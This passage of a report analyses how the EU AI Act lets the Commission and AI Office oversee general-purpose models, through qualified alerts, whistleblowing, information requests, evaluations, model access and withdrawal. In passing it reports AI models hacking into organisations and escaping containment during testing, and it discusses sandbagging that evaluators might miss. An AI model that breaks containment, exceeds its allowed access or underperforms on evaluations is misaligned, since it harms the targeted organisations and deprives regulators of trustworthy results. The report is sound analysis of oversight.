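The risk ground has no numerical threshold, and it can apply to a model that the Commission has never classified. The classification ground can rest on the training-compute threshold. An alert on the classification ground would be most useful if a provider had failed to notify the Commission, or if a model below the threshold seemed capable enough for the Commission to designate it.

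The alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It must also include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information it has gathered itself.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties.
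2. If they need unpublished information from a provider, the member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to obtain it. At least a third of the panel must authorise this request.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. With 60 members, that means 31.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider for corrective measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert.
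6. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. A rapporteur and two other panel members then advise the Commission on the measures.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide, counted from the day the alert is complete, and it can ask for more information at any time before it decides. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the AI Office asks a question on 12 March, and the panel answers on 26 March. The decision is then due on 9 April, two weeks after the answer, instead of 15 March. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask.

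The panel also depends on the AI Office for confidential evidence. The AI Office can refuse a request for a provider's information if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what the provider sends. An alert based on that information would need 31 votes, but at most three members would have read the evidence. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who draft an alert on their own initiative apparently do so unpaid.

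Recital 163 and Article 90 of the Act differ on what should follow an alert. The recital describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", while the article provides only that the European Commission "may" use its powers. The article takes priority over the recital, and the 2025 regulation confirms that follow-up is optional by allowing the AI Office to close an alert without taking any measures. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

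The Commission must therefore decide quickly on a qualified alert, but it doesn't have to respond in any particular way. It needs some discretion, because the panel could be mistaken or the AI Office might already be investigating the same risk. But it could easily explain either situation to the panel, so the need for discretion is a weak argument for letting it close an alert without giving reasons.

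According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an alert is one of two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model directly. The other is that the provider's information has proved insufficient.

### The scientific panel and its first months

Under the 2025 regulation, the Commission can appoint up to 60 experts to the panel for renewable two-year terms. It should choose one to three experts from each member state and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if enough qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of these countries.

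During their term, panel members cannot work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interests that might compromise their judgement, including those of close family, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. Someone who previously worked for an AI company can still join.

The Commission took applications for the scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 but did not announce the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Nobody could therefore issue a qualified alert during the first ten months in which providers had duties under the Act.

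All 60 places on the scientific panel are now filled. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the members. Most members work at universities. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control, whether models are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that helps to improve itself.

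The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. That account does not mention a qualified alert, and there is no public sign that the panel had issued one by early December 2026. The panel could have issued one confidentially. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", subject to exceptions for secrets, but the regulation does not specify whether this includes alerts.

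The panel may have been active and concerned even though it issued no alert. The AI Office was already questioning both companies, so a formal alert would have added little. Alerts will matter more if the panel sees a danger that the AI Office is reluctant to pursue.

### Whistleblowers

The Commission opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). It is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. They can remain anonymous throughout, because the AI Office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

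The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, gave the Commission limited advice on the policies of the AI Office's whistleblowing channel. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three staff members receive all the reports sent through the channel. The paper also quotes the Commission as welcoming information about possible breaches of the Act and about activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee worried about a model therefore does not need to know which article the company may have infringed.

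Whistleblowers can expect a fuller reply than other senders. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office has committed to confirm receipt within seven working days, tell the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. It has not committed to investigating every report.

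For the tool's first eight months, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on confidentiality for protection. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Before then, it protected some people because their reports also concerned areas such as product safety or data protection.

Koivula and Koch explain in an overview of the directive that it prohibits employers from responding to a report with measures such as dismissal, demotion or a pay cut. In a dispute, the employer has to show that its action was unrelated to the report. Whistleblowers are protected even if they are wrong about the breach, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

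This protection is weakest for some of the people who probably know the most. Staff in California can use the tool, but AIWI warns that they do not get the EU's protection against retaliation. To qualify, they would generally need an employment contract under EU law. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, which could matter for someone reporting unsafe practices before a model's release. Even within the EU, protection depends on each country's law implementing the directive, and the Commission found shortcomings in several of these laws in 2024.

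The directive also gives the AI Office a reason not to ignore reports. Whistleblowers can keep their protection if they go to the press after the authorities have failed to act appropriately within three months. They can also go to the press straight away and keep their protection if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

### Public disclosure

The AI Office can ask questions without first receiving a formal submission, and in 2026 companies' own announcements gave it reason to. According to McNeil, Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure days earlier. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies by mid-October.

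Publicity was probably a major reason for these inquiries, though it is hard to separate from the other routes. OpenAI had also filed an incident report about the German wiki, and the AI Office may have received tips it has not made public.

No rule sets how serious a published incident must be before the AI Office responds. The office can therefore act quickly on a newspaper article or a company's blog post, but a company that discloses an incident may face questions that a more secretive rival avoids. The Commission reduced this problem somewhat by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about every time their models had breached containment, including any cases they had not made public. It would have to ask other providers the same question to remove the advantage of staying silent.

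## Information requests and model evaluations

Once a concern has reached the AI Office, the European Commission can formally request information from the provider and have the model tested. For one kind of test, the AI Act requires the information request to come first. This is the clearest sequence of steps in the Act, but the AI Office can often avoid it.

### Requests for information

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of any general-purpose model for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It does not have to suspect a breach, so it can send standard questions to many companies at once. The first requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

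A request must state:

- its legal basis and purpose;
- what information the Commission requires;
- the deadline;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

A company's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

There is no minimum period for a reply. The procedural regulation requires the European Commission to consider the facts and everyone's interests when it sets a deadline. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

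Two of the delivery rules could cause trouble. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it, so a provider that replies on the last day needs the Commission to acknowledge the reply that same day. A file that contains malware counts as not received, though the Commission must tell the sender and allow time to correct the problem. This rule is awkward because the Commission may want to see attack code written by a model.

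The scientific panel can also prompt a request, for instance while it is preparing a qualified alert.

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the provider, before it sends a request for information or before the Commission requests access to a model. Before an access request, the Act says the dialogue should cover the company's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk, and its other procedures for reducing that risk. The dialogue could save work if, for example, the provider has already run a test that answers the question. But the Act sets no time limit for it, so a provider could delay a formal request by responding slowly.

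### Two routes to an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

| | To check compliance | To investigate systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any general-purpose model | Systemic-risk models only |
| Condition | The information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient | None |
| Possible prompt | Missing or contradictory answers | A qualified alert, among others |
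| AI Board | The AI Office must consult it | The AI Office must consult it |

Suppose a company reports that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and the AI Office doubts how the company scored the tests. To check compliance, the office would first have to request the test transcripts. If they settled the matter, the office could not evaluate the model to check compliance. If the company sent only a summary, the office could evaluate the model after consulting the Board. To investigate systemic risk, the office could consult the Board and evaluate the model without first asking the company for information.

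Most doubts about the safety of a systemic-risk model are also doubts about systemic risk, so the condition that requested information be insufficient will rarely delay the AI Office where the stakes are highest. The condition mainly protects providers of ordinary general-purpose models, and even their protection is limited, because the Act does not define "insufficient" and the AI Office decides what counts.

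The AI Office can investigate systemic risk without a qualified alert. Lawfare described an alert as one of only two grounds for an evaluation, but Article 92 introduces alerts with the words "in particular", so an alert is just one example of what can prompt an investigation. If an alert concerned a model outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission would probably have to designate the model before the office could evaluate it for systemic risk. It is also unclear whether the office could evaluate a model that a company has only used internally, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in development before release.

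The AI Office has to consult the Board but does not need its agreement, and Article 92 sets no deadline for this step.

An unsatisfactory answer allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, but the office can instead ask again or drop the matter. A yellow rating in the nuclear system, by contrast, obliges the regulator to look more closely.

### What access can mean

To get into a model, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access. The decision has to give the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, is more specific. Access may include:

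- APIs, which customers also use;
- source code, the human-readable text of the software;
- model weights, which let evaluators study the model's internal workings or train it further, for instance to see what it would do if it no longer refused requests;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model;
- internal access, up to every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

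The regulation does not specify what changing the system's state involves. It might mean altering a model's hidden instructions, or its internal activity partway through an answer, to see how its behaviour changes.

The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the system must respond and how many requests it must handle. A test of a hacking agent may need thousands of long runs, so a slow connection could ruin it even if the provider never refuses access. Providers must also remove any constraint that would "materially impede" a proper evaluation.

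Model weights were the most contested item on the list. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that weights are a prime target for criminals and hostile states, and noted that the Code of Practice does not require signatories to give them to outside evaluators. BSA considered controlled API access, joint testing or a secure computing environment enough.

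Uuk (2026) took the opposite view in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute. Uuk cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that its tests were not robust to sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. According to Uuk, METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. This is good evidence that ordinary API access can be insufficient, but weaker evidence that evaluators need the weights, because a company can show them a model's reasoning without handing over the weights.

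The final regulation keeps weights on the list, but it does not require them to leave the provider's computers. The Commission can set the conditions of access in each decision. Having evaluators work with the weights on the provider's computers would avoid much of the risk that BSA described.

BSA also wanted to remove source code, but the regulation could hardly have excluded it, because Article 92 names it. BSA's point about infrastructure was better. Many models run on cloud services that the provider does not control, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and host it. The final text makes no exception for these cases. This may not matter much for open-weight models, because the Commission could run them itself.

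### How the Commission chooses independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must have the relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers and be able to work carefully and objectively. The procedural regulation gives the Commission three ways to find them:

1. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, and may use the call to set up a standing list from which it later picks experts without another selection.
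2. It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
3. It can use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission looks at any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It also considers the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months, and earlier evaluations the expert carried out for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. For example, if a laboratory tested a model for its developer eight months ago, the Commission would have to take that contract into account, but could still appoint the laboratory to evaluate the same model if it considered the laboratory independent enough.

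Every expert must declare their interests, stay independent during the appointment and maintain adequate security. The Commission may end an appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

Providers can send the Commission their concerns about an expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. This is a high standard, and the regulation does not pause the evaluation in the meantime. (It also refers to the wrong paragraph when it describes this right, a slip that a provider's lawyers will surely notice.)

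CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, objected to using panel members as evaluators because the panel's job is to warn about risks. Its legal argument, that the AI Act does not give the panel the task of conducting evaluations, is weak because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. Its concern about impartiality is more reasonable. A member who voted for a qualified alert could end up testing whether the alert was justified, and the regulation has no rule against this.

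### What the consultation changed

The Commission published a draft of the procedural regulation on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final version on 20 July. PPC Land (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the draft in detail. These are the main differences in the rules on evaluations:

| | Draft | Final text |
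|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | No explicit link to the evaluation's purpose | Must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| When the provider must give access | In a "timely and effective" manner | Without undue delay, and by a deadline in the decision |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to disable and remove them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Contracts that count against independence | Past 12 months | At least the past 12 months |
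| Expert's declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
| Provider's concerns about an expert | No formal right to raise them | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Live data from the provider | Commission decides how it receives the data | Commission still decides, but may first invite proposals |

CCIA Europe and Uuk each got some of what they wanted. CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert, and Uuk had complained that experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest.

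The new limit on access only partly meets the industry's demands. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, had asked for access that was "necessary and proportionate", which is stricter than "appropriate". It had also objected that providers could not contest the terms of access before they had to comply. The final text lets providers ask for more time but includes no procedure for challenging the terms.

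CCIA Europe wanted the regulation to make access to a model a last resort, and BSA wanted a structured dialogue before every access request. The Commission adopted neither proposal. A last-resort rule would have added a condition to systemic-risk investigations that the Act does not contain. The case for a compulsory dialogue is stronger, since it could help the Commission request only the access it needs. But without a time limit, an uncooperative provider could easily have used the dialogue to stall.

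The regulation left out several of Uuk's proposals. It sets no minimum length for an evaluation and does not stop experts from taking a job with a provider soon afterwards. Uuk had proposed a 12-month ban to give experts less reason to produce favourable results in the hope of being hired. The European Medicines Agency, which Uuk used as a comparison, also restricts its experts' past ties to industry, over three years rather than one. Uuk accepted that the rules on past ties should start looser for AI because so few people are qualified to do the work.

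Uuk also asked for explicit access to versions of a model without safeguards. Leaving this out probably matters less, because the Commission can request whatever access a developer's employees have, and its testers often use such versions. A bigger gap is that nobody has to publish the results. The Commission could evaluate a model, find a serious weakness and agree on a remedy with the provider without the public hearing of it.

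### Switching off the logs

Companies normally log who uses their most sensitive systems and what those users do. The procedural regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Uuk supported this rule because a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them, for example by training it to refuse the evaluators' exact requests while leaving the underlying weakness in place. The Code's ban on training models on outside evaluators' tests has a similar aim, but a provider with no record of the tests would be unable to train on them.

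CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs conflicts with the provider's duty under Article 55 to keep its model secure. BSA added that without logs, a provider could not check whether evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) said that without the audit trail inspectors usually keep, the Commission might find it harder to prove how it reached its results if it later took measures against the provider.

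The actuaries' objection is the hardest to dismiss, because it applies even if everyone trusts the Commission. Switching off the provider's logs also creates a security risk, because the provider might not notice an intruder using an evaluator's stolen password.

Under the final text, the Commission can no longer have logging measures removed, but it can still have them disabled. The recitals don't explain why. BSA's suggestion of a jointly agreed logging protocol would have been better. For instance, the Commission could keep a complete log that the provider could see only after the evaluation or if there was a security breach. The Commission is free to do this voluntarily, but the regulation doesn't require it to keep a log.

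### Who would carry out an evaluation

The AI Office's AI Safety unit would probably lead the work. The unit had no head until Matthieu Delescluse got the job in December 2025, according to Bertuzzi's (2025) *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The office also lacked a lead scientific adviser at that point. The adviser would focus particularly on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, according to the job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025). Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, has since taken the post, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*.

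In July 2026, Stan reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. In September, the New York Times put the AI Safety unit at about 40 people and found that the technical know-how for enforcement was still being built up, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to the Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). If each evaluation took the Code's 20 business days, a unit of about 40 people could probably do a few a year but not regularly inspect every provider's latest model.

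The AI Office put out a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six lots each cover one type of risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), another member of the group, will develop tests for biological threats and has a similar contract with the US government.

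These contracts could give the AI Office a common set of tests to run on every company's models, which would make the results comparable. The Office would still have to decide what score is too high. Contractors that evaluate a model on the Commission's behalf must meet the independence rules for experts, but those that only design tests presumably do not have to.

The AI Office is also considering a closer form of testing. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Permanent teams would be closer to the NRC's resident inspectors than anything in the regulation, which requires a separate decision each time the AI Office seeks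 access.

Martino Lena argues that access alone is not enough, because companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible while leaving them to the companies. Signatories already have to explain some of these choices in their Model Reports, and the Commission can ask about the rest under Article 91. A common format would still help the AI Office compare the explanations, which each company currently writes in its own way.

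When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, a Commission spokesman mentioned evaluations among the available powers, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Despite its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model by early December. One could still be under way, because neither Article 92 nor the procedural regulation requires the Commission to announce evaluations.

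## Mitigation, market restriction and withdrawal

If the European Commission is not satisfied with a provider's answers or with the results of an evaluation, Article 93 of the AI Act lets it ask the provider to improve its compliance, make the model safer or remove the model from the EU market. A national authority that wants a general-purpose model removed from its own market has to ask the Commission to act.

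### The three clauses of Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the text. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

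Clause (a) mostly concerns paperwork. Article 53 sets out the documentation and copyright duties of ordinary providers, and Article 54 requires most non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. A company that never published a summary of its training content could expect such a request.

Under clause (b), the concern has to come from the Commission's own evaluation or one that independent experts carried out for it. A company's own test results are not enough. When OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber offence, the Commission could not have requested mitigation under clause (b) without first evaluating Astra or having independent experts do so. The Act doesn't define "serious and substantiated", and no test score automatically meets the standard.

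Clause (c) contains the harshest measures and the fewest conditions. It applies to every general-purpose model and does not require an evaluation, systemic risk or an infringement. Lawyers and officials tend to describe a higher threshold. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says these measures are for "serious cases", and a Commission spokesman quoted by Cornelißen spoke of "extreme cases", but neither phrase appears in the article.

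The EU's general principle of proportionality partly fills this gap. The Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court if a better filter would have solved the problem. But proportionality does not rule out a mild restriction. The Commission could ask a company not to offer a model's agent functions in the EU until it fixed a flaw. This restriction would work much like a mitigation measure, but without the evaluation that clause (b) requires.

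### What restriction, withdrawal and recall mean

Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Act doesn't define "restriction", but the term presumably means any limit on that supply, such as selling only to vetted customers.

Under Article 3(17), withdrawal means preventing an AI system that is already in the supply chain from being made available. Recall goes further and affects existing users. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that Article 3(16) defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions cover AI systems, but Article 93 applies the terms to models without adapting them.

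For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, this hardly matters, because the provider can switch off access. Perez describes a recent case in which the US government ordered Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a classifier to block that method, then restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. A restriction aimed at some users can therefore cut off all of them, though one limited to the EU would be easier to apply, since companies already choose the countries where they offer a service.

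Recall makes much less sense for a model whose weights anyone can download. The provider can delete its download page, ask other hosting sites to do the same and warn the companies that build on the model, but it cannot retrieve or disable the copies on other people's computers. In its comments on the draft procedural regulation, CCIA Europe warned that emergency measures might be technically unworkable for open-source models. Because the definition of recall refers to measures "aiming at" a return or shutdown, a provider could probably comply by making a proper effort, even if most copies survived. The Commission's power is therefore most useful before an open model is released, but the Commission may not yet have the Model Report at that point.

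Perez also points out that the Commission's power covers a model's availability on the market, and that the Act gives no public authority the power to stop a running AI system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so taking a product off the EU market would not have stopped them. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts have questioned how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases.

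Clause (c) is still unusual. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world and found no other binding provision for halting a general-purpose model itself, rather than the systems and services built on it.

### The missing Article 55

Clause (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. Commentators tend to overlook this omission. Koivula and Koch describe the clause as covering providers' "obligations" in general, as does Lawfare.

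The broad reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's text. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, Article 55 applies "in addition to the obligations listed in Articles 53 and 54", so the Act treats Article 55's duties as separate. Recital 164 gives the broad reading some support, because it describes requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations and makes no exception for Article 55, but a recital cannot add Article 55 to a list that omits it.

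The omission of Article 55 from clause (a) may have been deliberate. Clause (b) deals with systemic risk and has a stricter condition, which would have little effect if the Commission could request the same mitigation under clause (a). But this explains only part of the omission, because Article 55 covers more than mitigation. If a company reported its serious incidents months late, for example, an evaluation of the model would not reveal the delay, so clause (b) would not help, and clause (a) does not mention the duty to report.

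The Commission can work around the problem by fining a provider directly for infringing Article 55, requesting a restriction under clause (c), or relying on the provider's general duty to cooperate under Article 53. The first two are harsh responses to a late report, and the third rests on a weak legal basis. The July 2026 amendments to the Act were a good opportunity to add two words to clause (a), but they left it unchanged.

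### Whether a provider can refuse

Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" measures, which might suggest that a provider is free to decline. Lawyers describe the power in different ways. Perez writes that the Commission can "require" a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor uses "require" for mitigation but "request" for restriction, withdrawal and recall, although Article 93 uses "request" for all four.

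Koivula and Koch note that Article 93, unlike the articles on information requests and access to models, contains no express duty to comply. But the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with a requested measure, which they connect to the duty to cooperate. A request is therefore binding in practice, and for that reason a provider could probably challenge it in the EU's courts, though bringing a case would not by itself suspend the measure.

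The wording of Article 93 matters most if a company would rather pay a fine than comply. When the operator of a non-compliant AI system ignores a national authority, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The Commission can penalise a provider that keeps selling a non-compliant model, but Article 93 doesn't let it restrict or remove the model on its own authority.

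### The right to be heard

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market. Those rights apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*.

Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before it acts, it must give the company at least ten working days to comment. It can skip this step if the matter is too urgent for reasons of health, safety or another public interest that the law protects, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

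These rights are a minimum, and more specific rules in the AI Act take priority. For example, a company facing a fine receives the Commission's preliminary findings and has more time to respond to them.

### Binding commitments

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers mitigation measures during the dialogue, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Lawfare compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

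Commitments suit both the company, which avoids a finding against it, and the Commission, which can obtain mitigation without the evaluation that clause (b) requires. The AI Office has a small staff, so it will probably find this attractive. The danger is that it accepts a vague commitment, such as a promise to "strengthen safeguards", to close a file.

A good commitment would include a number and a date. For instance, a company could promise that its model will refuse at least 95 per cent of a secret set of dangerous requests, that an outside laboratory will repeat the test every quarter, and that the company will restrict access if the result falls below 95 per cent. This would write indicator-triggered escalation for a single company into a legally binding decision. The nuclear regulator's letters of commitments to its worst performers work similarly. Article 93 allows such commitments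 but does not require them to be measurable or oblige the Commission to publish them.

The penalty for breaching a binding commitment is also unclear. Koivula and Koch list four grounds for fining a provider, and such a breach is not expressly among them. The Commission might argue that a commitment counts as a measure under Article 93, or it could return to the infringement it originally suspected. Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows only that the Commission takes commitments into account when setting the size of a fine.

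### Interim measures

The procedural regulation adds a power for emergencies. Under Article 5(3), the European Commission can order interim measures against a provider, including a ban on making a model available. It has to meet three conditions:

- It has not yet opened proceedings that could end in a fine.
- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.
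- There is a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete this power from the draft. It argued that the AI Act and the market surveillance regulation provide for interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the law it implements. Uuk strongly supported the power, because failures in a model can spread quickly to the products built on it and EU law allows precautionary action against serious risks.

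The final regulation gives CCIA Europe's legal argument some support. Its stated legal basis is two provisions of the Act, on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, rather than Article 93. Any interim measures must also come before proceedings open, which makes it harder to describe them as a detail of how proceedings work. The recitals don't mention interim measures. However, Article 93(1)(c) already lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal, so the Act provides for that outcome. The EU's courts would have to settle the question, and they will have no occasion to until the Commission uses the power. In early December 2026, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

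CCIA Europe also complained that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. This objection is weaker because Article 94 applies anyway. The regulation describes urgency in terms close to those of the exception in Article 18, which suggests the Commission expects to act first and hear the provider afterwards.

Uuk made two requests of his own, and the Commission adopted neither. He wanted the text to confirm that interim measures cover models already on the market, which the word "including" suggests but does not settle. He also wanted the Commission to keep the power after opening proceedings, and called the cut-off arbitrary. His second request has a precedent in EU competition law. In 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp during its antitrust investigation, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures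 to ensure free access to WhatsApp*. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have had to order this before it opened the case.

Two further gaps could make interim measures hard to use. Article 5(3) sets no limit on how long they last. The four grounds for a fine that Koivula and Koch list also don't include disobeying an interim measure, so the Commission might have to make a parallel request under Article 93 to be able to impose a penalty.

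### The whole ladder

The table puts the steps in order of severity. The hearing rights in the fifth column come from Article 94, except for fines.

| Step | Legal basis | Condition | Who is consulted | What the provider can do | Must an earlier step come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Act, Arts. 91–93 | None | No one | Explain its safeguards; offer commitments | No, and the AI Office can skip it |
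| Information request | Act, Art. 91 | Information is necessary to assess compliance | No one | Ask for more time | No |
| Evaluation to check compliance | Act, Art. 92(1)(a) | Information is insufficient | AI Board | Object to experts; ask for more time | **Yes: an information request** |
| Evaluation of systemic risk | Act, Art. 92(1)(b) | The model is in the systemic-risk class | AI Board | Object to experts; ask for more time | No |
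| Request to comply with Arts. 53 and 54 | Act, Art. 93(1)(a) | Necessary and appropriate | No one | Comment first | No |
| Request for mitigation | Act, Art. 93(1)(b) | Serious and substantiated concern | No one | Comment first; offer commitments | **Yes: an evaluation** |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Act, Art. 93(1)(c) | Necessary and appropriate | No one | Comment first, or afterwards if urgent | No |
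| Interim measures | Procedural regulation, Art. 5(3) | Urgency and a first-sight infringement | No one | Comment first, or afterwards if urgent | No, but only before proceedings open |
| Fine | Act, Art. 101 | One of four grounds | No one outside the case | Answer the preliminary findings | **Yes: preliminary findings** |

After a qualified alert, the AI Board and the scientific panel also have a role before any of these measures.

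Only a few provisions require the Commission to move in order from information to evaluation to measures, although Lawfare describes its powers as "designed to escalate in sequence". The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model without first asking it any questions, and the procedural regulation confirms that it can use its powers under the Act before it opens proceedings for a fine.

Lawfare's description fits the European Commission's stated policy better than the law. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. A company can therefore expect a gradual approach but could not easily hold the Commission to one.

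Each step up is also optional. The Commission "may" request, evaluate, order and fine, but no result obliges it to do any of these, so even after a very poor evaluation result, a provider knows only which steps the Commission is allowed to take next.

### A slow case

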